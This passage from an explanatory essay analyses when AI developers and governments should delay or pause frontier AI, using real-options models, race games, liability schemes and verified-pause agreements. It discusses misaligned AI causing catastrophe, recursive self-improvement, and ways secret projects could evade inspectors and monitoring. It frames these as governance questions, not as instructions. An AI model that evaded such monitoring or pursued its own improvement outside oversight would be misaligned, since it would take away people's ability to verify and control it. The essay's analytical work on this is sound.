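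If safety research produces nothing, slower development makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer takes the same steps, so step hazard is unchanged, but the developer spends longer at each level. In one of Gan's examples, a rule reserves 25% of capacity for safety research and cuts the share for making models more capable from 50% to 7.7%, which slows development by a year. If the research is useless, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes developers do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows them most when their models are most dangerous.

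### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Gan examines two promises a regulator might make. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The other is a deadline that limits how many months late any capability level may arrive, because a rival could otherwise catch up. The difficulty is that the regulator has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research will be.

In Gan's numerical example, the ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, high enough to expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. This hazard is 57 times the combined ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.

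At the productivity Gan assumes, a developer that put all its capacity into safety research could halve the hazard every 2.9 months. The total is therefore at least

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. Both promises can be kept in this case. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, both promises can't be kept under any policy, because even 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too short.

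A real policy also has to leave some capacity for making models more capable. Gan proposes that the developer spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follow the original development path a year late. By then its computing capacity has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of that capacity to keep to the original pace, compared with half before, and can put the rest into safety research. Under this plan, the developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Gan does not determine whether some other plan could work between 57% and 69%.

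At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for development at full speed. Gan calculates the 75% figure with fully productive research, so the true difference is larger. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. The loss is concentrated at the start because they get no service for the first 30 months. A company with large compute commitments would find it very hard to survive that delay.

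Better evidence about safety research would reduce the value lost by keeping the promises. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the developer would need to spend only the first 7.5 months on safety research and could then serve customers. This delay would reduce the five-year value by 4.1%, and the probability of catastrophe would again be about 8%.

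The plan depends on early safety knowledge staying useful for later models. If half of it became useless by the end of development, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. The risk ceiling is also a weak guarantee by itself. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's plan does much better because its risk is well below the ceiling most of the time.

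### When a pause helps and when it hurts

A pause adds state hazard while it lasts but gives researchers time to make later models safer. For a short pause, Gan values each month at

mA − w,

where m is the proportion of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the current model. Like Binder's formula, this compares the safety gained by waiting with the danger of waiting. At the start, a month of research at the usual level is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. Its value becomes negative at about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent.

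A pause can reduce the risk even if researchers learn nothing, provided computing capacity keeps growing. If a developer stops for 12 months at the beginning, its capacity quadruples in that time. Gan assumes that this doubles the speed of research, so the developer moves through the later levels faster. It finishes only about five months late and spends about a quarter less time at the most dangerous levels. The pause adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first model is fairly safe, and reduces the later hazard by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

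Starting the pause later brings roughly the same saving, but waiting is more dangerous because the developer has a more capable model by then. The two effects are equal for a pause that starts at about month 13. If a 12-month pause starts after that and nobody learns anything during it, it makes a catastrophe more likely.

The benefit of the early pause also depends on fast progress being no more dangerous per step than slow progress. If a developer makes more mistakes when rushing to catch up, the pause could increase the risk. Bostrom lists the similar danger that unused computing capacity builds up during a pause and AI then advances explosively.

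Gan's results also test Bostrom's advice to reach capability first and pause afterwards. In Gan's main example, a 12-month pause works best at the start of development if the developer moves the freed capacity into safety research, and it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The best starting date stays the same even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development. Waiting is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. In that case, the best time to start is about month 9, which reduces the probability to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

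The two models disagree mainly because developers in Bostrom's model can build and study a superintelligence without risking a catastrophe. In Gan's model, both building a more capable system and keeping it are dangerous, so an early pause is more attractive.

### Which inputs are measurements

The precision of these results can be misleading, because the models rely mostly on judgments:

| Input | Value | Basis |
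|---|---|---|
| Death rate before launch | 1 in 40 a year | Estimate from population statistics |
| Death rate after launch | 1 in 1,400 a year | Measured for healthy young adults, assumed for everyone after launch |
| Launch risk and rate of safety progress | 1% to 99%, and 0% to 99% a year | Illustrative ranges chosen by Bostrom |
| Growth of computing capacity | Doubles every six months | Past trend, assumed to continue |
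| Development time and risk at full speed | 18 months and 75% | Judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Split between state and step hazard | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of usual safety research | 8.3% | Calculated by Gan from other judgments |

The last figure, 2.9 months per halving, is especially uncertain because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this policy as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The figure comes from this calculation and an assumption about how much extra capacity speeds up research.

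Other estimates of the full-speed risk are much lower. Gan cites a 25% estimate from one group of forecasters and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. The productivity requirements of 57% and 69% stay the same at these lower risk levels only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. With the original ceiling, a lower starting risk would make both promises easier to keep.

The 12-month deadline is also a judgment, based on the AI Futures Project's guess at how long a rival would take to catch up with a leading developer that had paused. Gan treats this period as fixed, although a real rival might speed up or slow down in response to the pause.

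## How competition changes the value of waiting

A developer that holds back a frontier model risks a rival releasing a similar one first, whereas a company with an oil lease can put off drilling without losing the field to a neighbour.

Suppose the developer in the running case cares about harm from anyone's model but counts benefits only if it earns them. If it waits, there is a probability q that a rival will deploy an equally risky model in the meantime and take the whole market. The developer then earns nothing and still faces a 10% chance of losing 500. If the rival holds back, waiting is worth 72, as before. The value of waiting is now

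(1 − q) × 72 − q × 50 = 72 − 122q.

This is less than the 40 from deploying now if q is above about 26%.

The rival's model would bring the same benefits and risks as the developer's, so its release would also be worth 40 to everyone combined. Waiting would therefore be worth 72 − 32q in total, which is never less than the 40 from releasing. When q is between 26% and 100%, competition makes the developer release the model even though waiting would be worth more to everyone combined.

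### Why rivals rush, and why they sometimes both wait

In a preemption game, each player wants to act just before the other. If two identical firms can take the same opportunity and the first to act gets all of it, a firm that plans to wait will lose it to the other, which would move slightly earlier. One of them therefore acts as soon as the payoff is positive. The option to wait is then worth nothing, so the NPV rule gives the right answer.

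*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) shows that rivalry can also have the opposite effect. In its model, two firms compete for one patent, whose value changes unpredictably. Either can pay a fixed cost to start a research project, which then succeeds at a random time, so the firm that starts second can still win the patent.

Suppose the interest rate is 4%, the patent's value has no upward or downward trend, and each project succeeds at a rate of 20% a year. A firm without a rival would break even if it started when the patent was worth 1.2 times the cost of the project. The formulas in Weeds then give these values, as multiples of the cost, at which firms should start:

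| Volatility of the patent's value | A firm with no rival | The first firm in a race | Both firms, if they hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.3 | Not sustainable |
| 50% | 5.9 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

At 20% volatility, the fear of preemption removes almost all the value of waiting. At 50%, the firms may still race, or both may hold back and wait even longer than a firm with no rival would. Once one firm starts, the other risks losing the patent while it waits, so it follows sooner. This leaves the first firm with only a short head start, so the firms do better to put off the race until the patent is worth much more. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

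Two AI developers might similarly delay an expensive training run if each expected the other to respond quickly. But the firms in this model can lose only what they invest, whereas a misaligned AI system could also harm the developer that held back.

### When both sides would suffer the catastrophe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) adds this shared harm. Two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do.

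Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. In this model, p is the chance that the AGI is aligned, and D is the loss that each player suffers if it isn't. The leader, which deploys first, expects

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I.

The follower expects

SpV − (1 − p)D.

A player races when leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. A player therefore races when

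V > I / [(1 − 2S)p].

The leader makes a gain only if its own payoff is above zero, which requires

V > [I + (1 − p)D] / [(1 − S)p].

Suppose deployment costs 10, second place earns nothing, and there is an 80% chance of alignment. If each player's loss from ruin increases from 200 to 1,000, the break-even threshold rises from 62.5 to 262.5, but the racing threshold stays at 10 / 0.8 = 12.5.

If AGI is worth 40 and ruin is worth −200, the leader expects 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and the follower expects −40. Each player would rather lose 18 than 40, so both try to deploy first, although neither would deploy if it had no rival. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

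The May 2026 draft contains two algebraic errors here, but its main conclusion survives them. Its condition for the gap to exist includes V, although neither threshold depends on V. The thresholds actually imply a gap when

(1 − p)D > I × S / (1 − 2S),

provided S is below one half. If second place earns nothing, any loss from catastrophe is enough. The draft also measures the width of the gap as the racing threshold minus the break-even threshold, which gives a negative number that falls as D rises. The width should be the break-even threshold minus the racing threshold. It is 50 when ruin costs 200 and 250 when ruin costs 1,000, so the gap does widen as the catastrophe gets worse, as Tan concludes.

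### If the rival might wait too

The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of alignment. Under that assumption, holding back does not make the catastrophe less likely.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue. The threshold for a first strike is [I + (1 − p)D] / p, which rises with the losses from war. The break-even threshold for AGI has the same formula when second place earns nothing. The two situations differ only in what a side that holds back expects the other to do.

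In the running case, q measures that expectation. If D replaces the loss of 500, waiting is better than deploying now when

D > 180 × (1 + 4q) / (1 − q).

| Chance that the rival deploys if the developer waits | Loss above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 180 |
| 25% | 480 |
| 50% | 1,080 |
| 75% | 2,880 |
| 90% | 8,280 |
| 100% | No loss is large enough |

The bottom row shows Tan's result. In every other row, the risk of a bad enough catastrophe deters the developer, although the catastrophe has to be very bad if the rival is likely to deploy.

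The size of the catastrophe also changes the kind of problem the players face. Suppose that in Tan's example AGI is worth 40, each player gets zero if both hold back, and a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy. One player's expected payoffs are then:

| Cost of ruin to each player | Both hold back | It deploys alone | It holds back alone | Both try to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 6 | −16 | −5 |
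| 200 | 0 | −18 | −40 | −29 |

If the loss from ruin is 80, the players face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by deploying whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. If the loss is 200, a player that trusts the other to hold back should hold back too, and would deploy only for fear that the other will. The incentive to deploy regardless of the other player disappears once the loss exceeds 110.

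Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result. In their model, two countries choose simultaneously between normal and accelerated development. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived downsides of acceleration, they are likely to accelerate. If the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adding risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

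Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas the real players are already racing. That is a claim about q, and the public evidence on it is mixed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

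A month later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going (Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). These statements fit the case in which the loss from ruin is 200, because the companies say they would prefer to hold back together but expect their rivals to carry on. However, companies lose nothing by making such statements, so the statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

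The disagreement affects what to expect after a smaller AI disaster. Tan predicts that such a warning shot would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make the players raise their estimate of D. That holds if each player is certain the other will deploy. If they are unsure, a higher estimate of D gives both more reason to wait, and each may realise that this is true of the other.

### When each developer thinks itself safer

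A developer may believe that its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. It then has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If second place earns nothing, its racing threshold becomes

[I − D × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance)] / own chance of alignment.

If the developer thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, the loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out and pushes the developer to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 75%. If catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, the threshold for racing falls from 12.5 to zero, so the developer would race however little AGI was worth. If the loss would be 1,000, a difference of one percentage point would be enough to bring the threshold to zero.

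This reasoning is sound if the developer really is safer and its rival is about to deploy, because going first then reduces the risk for everyone. But two developers can't both be the safer one, so if each believes it is, at least one is hurrying by mistake, and each gives the other a reason to hurry. Tan finds the same kind of argument in the public statements of several company leaders, including Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier and Elon Musk's for founding xAI.

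A warning shot could make this worse. If a developer blamed the accident on its rival's carelessness, it would raise its estimate of D and see a wider safety gap between itself and the rival. Both changes would lower its racing threshold.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan compares the race with the choice of a planner that counts both players' gains and losses. The planner would deploy AGI only if

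V > [I + 2(1 − p)D] / p.

With the earlier figures and a ruin cost of 200, this threshold is 112.5, compared with 12.5 for racing. Tan proposes two ways to bring the racing threshold up to the planner's.

One is a liability that only the leader pays if its AGI is misaligned. Because the follower doesn't pay it, the liability doesn't cancel out. A liability of 400, or twice the cost of ruin to each player, raises the racing threshold to

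(10 + 0.2 × 400) / 0.8 = 112.5.

The liability shifts the range of AGI values in which players deploy at a loss, although Tan concludes that it eliminates this range. It also raises the leader's break-even threshold from 62.5 to 162.5, so when AGI is worth between 112.5 and 162.5, a player will still deploy at an expected loss to itself. This is much less worrying than the original problem, because deployment in the new range benefits the two players taken together.

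Nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. The deposit could then be much smaller than the formula's 400. The leader would pay that with a probability of only 20%, so a certain penalty of 80 would have the same effect.

Tan accepts that no developer could deposit twice the cost of human extinction, and considers liability more practical for disasters that people would survive. Smaller amounts would still help. A liability of 100, for example, would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 37.5.

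The other remedy is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, the winner promises in advance to give others part of its gains. The racing threshold reaches the planner's when the follower's share is

S = (1 − p)D / [I + 2(1 − p)D] = 40 / 90 ≈ 44%.

The leader's break-even threshold is also 112.5 at this share, so prize-sharing eliminates the gap. But the follower's share has to be close to half. If the follower gets a quarter, the racing threshold rises only to 25.

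The promise also has to be believable. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate its rival economically and militarily, and a winner that powerful could break its promise. Prize-sharing therefore looks more workable between companies under one legal system than between rival countries.

### Required delays and minimum standards

Qi studies a simpler race between two companies whose models improve the longer they work on them. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, and a model released too early does more harm to outsiders.

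Suppose a model's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), the discount rate is 10%, and the first company to release gets 60% of the market. A company with no rival would release after about 2.4 years, at a quality of 0.91. With a rival, one company releases after only 0.72 years, at a quality of 0.51. At that date, 60% of the market with the weaker model is worth as much as 40% with the better model released at 2.4 years. Qi's draft, marked preliminary, has both companies releasing at the early date, but under the draft's own payoffs, one of them would do better to wait until 2.4 years and accept the smaller share.

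A regulator might try to slow this race by requiring a waiting period between the announcement of a finished model and its release. Qi assumes that the company can't improve the model during this period, and concludes that the delay would make released models worse, because companies would announce earlier by the length of the delay and release on the same date as before. A three-month delay would lower the first model's quality from 0.51 to 0.37.

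The payoffs in the draft don't support this conclusion. If both companies face the same delay, every possible plan loses the same proportion of its value, so the best announcement date doesn't change and the same model comes out three months later.

Qi's concern is more convincing if the delay applies to only one of the companies. A company whose foreign rival is exempt might have to stop work on its model three months before the rival does to release it on the same day. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting developers fix faults during the review.

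Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, because neither company can then gain by releasing a model below it. Defining the standard is difficult. Qi points out that an imprecise one may work like a simple delay, and that companies may release first in countries where it doesn't apply.

### How close the rivals are

The value of waiting depends on how soon a rival could act. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) provides some evidence from 30 frontier model versions, 8 of them from Anthropic, the leading developer in its data. Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's.

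A developer in this market can't expect to have the frontier to itself for long. But the same figure is evidence against a winner-takes-all race, at least for ordinary releases, because Anthropic kept its position while often releasing just after someone else. A short delay may hurt a developer much less than Tan's model implies. AGI could be different if it gave the winner a permanent lead.

The study also models the release race and finds that a planner would release models more often than competing companies do. Qi reaches the opposite conclusion, partly by counting the harm that early releases do to outsiders.

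For the running case, suppose a rival's release is equally likely on any day and takes M months to arrive on average. The chance that it arrives during a wait of T months is

q = 1 − e^(−T/M).

The chance of being beaten stays below 26% only if T is less than about 0.3 × M. If the rival is three months away on average, the developer can wait about four weeks. If the rival is a year away, it can wait between three and four months. These limits assume that a developer that comes second earns nothing. If it still earned half of the 72, it could accept a 37% chance of being beaten and wait about 50% longer.

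Most figures for longer leads are judgments, such as Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months for Claude Mythos Preview and the 12-month deadline in Gan's model.

The race models for countries rely on assumptions instead of measurements. Tan's model and the one by Abraham and colleagues both treat the two sides as evenly matched, so their results don't show how long a country with a real lead could reasonably wait. Release dates don't settle the question either, because they leave out AI models that developers use internally and haven't announced.

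### What rivals can see of each other

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh focus on how well rivals can observe each other's progress. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two companies keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. All the danger is step hazard, so it ends when both have stopped.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, a higher hazard shortens the race. A company can stop first, knowing that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Slow detection weakens the incentive to stop first, because the rival keeps advancing and the danger continues until the rival notices. If detection is slow enough, one possible equilibrium is for both to race until disaster, since neither would gain by stopping alone.

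Whether companies stop also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company fears its rival might be a type that never stops. With the values used in their charts and an average detection time of two units, both companies always race to disaster if each sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race forever. When trust is low, faster detection can do harm, because a company loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop.

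These results change if the danger continues after the companies stop, as state hazard does. How fast the hazard grows then determines how much the companies hold back, and a high but constant hazard doesn't restrain them at all. Companies that already face a severe risk have less future profit to protect, so they lose less by going further.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. Disaster can happen only while the most capable model is ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own model improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's model improves.

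If the hazard is constant whenever models are ahead of safety research, its size determines what two evenly matched companies can do:

| Hazard | Possible outcomes | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They can't keep to the safe pace | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | They may race or keep to the safe pace | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can keep to the safe pace, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium | Above 1 |

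Greater danger restrains the companies here, unlike in Tan's model, because each can see what the other does and respond. Faster safety research also helps, because companies that keep to the safe pace give up less growth. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

In the middle range, both companies would earn more if both kept to the safe pace, but neither can make that happen alone. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gains only a brief period of safety.

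Secret progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out, it can build a lead before the rival can respond. In the middle range, the companies can keep to the safe pace only if this hidden period is short enough. With the values in the table, the longest hidden period they can tolerate is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a more dangerous race is less tempting to start.

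Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators such as METR could shorten the hidden period by working inside the companies and reporting on internal models. A company might benefit from committing to reveal its progress, even though secrecy would give it a head start, because a rival has less reason to race if it can see the company holding back.

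## Preparing the means to slow development later

Rival developers are more likely to hold back together if each can see what the others are doing and respond to it. That takes inspectors, legal powers and agreed measurements, most of which do not exist and could take years to set up. A government therefore has to decide separately whether to slow AI development now and whether to fund the ability now to slow it later.

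### Slowing down or paying for brakes

Suppose the developers in the running case would all release immediately because each fears the others will release first, so only a rule that binds all of them can produce a delay. As before, a delay of one period reveals whether a model is misaligned. The government does not yet know how risky the next model will look. There is an 80% chance that early evidence will indicate a 3% probability of misalignment, and a 20% chance that it will indicate 10%.

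At 3%, immediate release is worth 82 and waiting is worth 77.6, so a delay loses 4.4. At 10%, a delay gains 32. If the government orders a delay today, whatever the evidence turns out to be, it can expect to gain

0.2 × 32 − 0.8 × 4.4 = 2.9.

If it sets up the means to impose a delay but decides only when the evidence arrives, its expected gain is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4. Ordering the delay today also has a positive NPV, but keeping the choice open is worth more than twice as much. Both policies need the same inspectors and legal powers, and neither policy is worthwhile if those cost more than its expected gain.

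The option's value of 6.4 assumes that the means to slow development are ready when the evidence arrives. Suppose they take two years to build, and the evidence has the same chance of arriving each day until it arrives, with an average wait of four years. A government that starts building today has a 61% chance of being ready in time, which reduces the option's value to 3.9. If it starts a year later, the chance falls to 47% and the value to 3.0. As with data centres, a long construction time is a reason to start before anyone knows whether the result will be useful.

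The value of preparing ways to slow development also depends on who may use them, what evidence would prompt their use, and how long they would keep working. Proposals published in 2026 address these questions very unevenly.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform the economy within ten years, that nobody can predict how, that such a technology will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build.

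Most of the proposed measures would give governments better information. Developers would report safety results to a government office and publish material that is less sensitive. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection even if no law had been broken. Governments would also pay for more testing, hire more experts and set security standards to prevent the theft of model weights. The burden on companies can be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.

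Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to advanced AI would justify the expense. However, high stakes alone do not justify the spending, because a testing institute is useless if ministers would ignore its warnings.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. A government that adopted all their proposed measures would know much more about when to slow development, but it might still have to pass a law first.

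### The statements of June and July 2026

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research. By May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The company's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point but thought it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

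Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic added the condition that several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls this an extremely complex process of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down.

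On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back international work on the technology and governance that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces the full text and counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the statement. By one count, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

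The wording allowed people with very different views to sign. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping AI development, while another thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. The Decoder also noted disagreement among the signatories. An advantage of asking for an option is that people can agree to prepare the means to slow development without agreeing on when to use them. But the disagreement will return when someone has to decide whether to slow down, probably with less time to resolve it.

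Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization, and that a bridge with such odds of collapse would be closed at once. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security incidents to the replacement of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. Other critics opposed even preparation because they saw it as a step towards international tyranny.

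The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a fuller argument for "building the brakes". He argues that if safety research needs more time than a race allows, a civilization that cannot slow down has no way to survive. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by several years. But he is fairly pessimistic about regulation even within one country, and more so about agreements between rival countries.

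### How long a verified pause can last

Slowing development in only one country can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that the monthly risk ceiling from his earlier paper would raise the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97% if a foreign rival kept racing. The ceiling slows the leading country most when its models are most dangerous, which lets the rival catch up.

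In Gan's example, the rival starts six months behind. It advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

The leader could use those 12 months to pause alone, which would cut the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A 12-month pause by both countries would lower it only slightly more, to 27%. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, which reduces the probability to 7% at 24 months and 2.3% at 36. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the rival's development remains dangerous until it is also complete, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% probability of catastrophe.

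During an agreed pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's earlier paper, so a rival that begins to cheat later in the pause catches up sooner. It would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The leader has only that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

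Gan then calculates whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country catches it in time, both go back to racing. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the probability of being caught in time, P, satisfies

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − P) + 1.0 × P,

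which requires P to be at least 32%.

Suppose monitoring would expose a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond. Then P is 1 − e^(−mw), so mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Because the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay for an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The agreement can therefore work only if

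w ≥ 0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

The rival's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months after 18.9 months of pause. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
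| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |
| The rival also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

In the second row, the agreement holds until the planned restart at month 36 is too close for cheating to succeed.

The dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence. The result is very different if the payoffs match the catastrophe risks in his own simulation. Racing is then so dangerous early in the pause that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheat. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

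The standard for monitoring in the model is also low. A country that cheated would have a 32% chance of being caught in time, so it would succeed 68% of the time, which governments might not accept. To limit the chance of successful cheating to 10% at the start of the pause, they would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either would pay for in the example.

The shrinking catch-up time is a more general problem than the exact dates. It affects Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips could last longer. But developers have already signed long-term contracts for computing capacity, and a freeze would force them to break or renegotiate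 many of these.

### What inspectors could miss

Chips are easier to monitor than algorithmic advances. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. If the compute needed halved every four months, the first project would take only about 13 months. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments, but AI that automates research could speed it up.

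Carlsmith thinks that a large group of countries could use controls on compute to prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he doubts that they would work for decades. Detecting all secret research would require surveillance so extensive that it would be frightening in itself.

Restarting development may be harder to arrange than stopping it. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, and then approve its next model. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and any secrets that leaked could help a hidden project catch up. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would give up part of its lead. An agreement only to stop would avoid this problem, but it would leave everyone without a way to decide when a model was safe enough.

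### What should trigger the brakes

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular precaution if a particular condition arises. Developers have published such commitments in their safety policies, usually tying stronger safeguards to evidence that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The developer thus decides in advance what evidence would make it exercise its option to stop.

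A developer can also rewrite its own commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Both changes make sense for a company that expects its rivals to keep going, but they leave the commitment weakest under competitive pressure, when it would matter most.

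Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers agree to pause together. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause similar work. The companies might need legal permission to do this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A government could, with little effort, make a later pause possible by granting that permission in advance.

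Laws have often used training compute as a trigger because it is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold can catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A higher threshold can miss frontier models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although compute remains important for research.

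According to Epoch AI, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first phase of training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more compute reliably meant a stronger model. Developers now also improve models by training them on synthetic data, training them to imitate stronger models, and training them further in reasoning. The usual ways of counting compute often leave out some of the compute these methods use.

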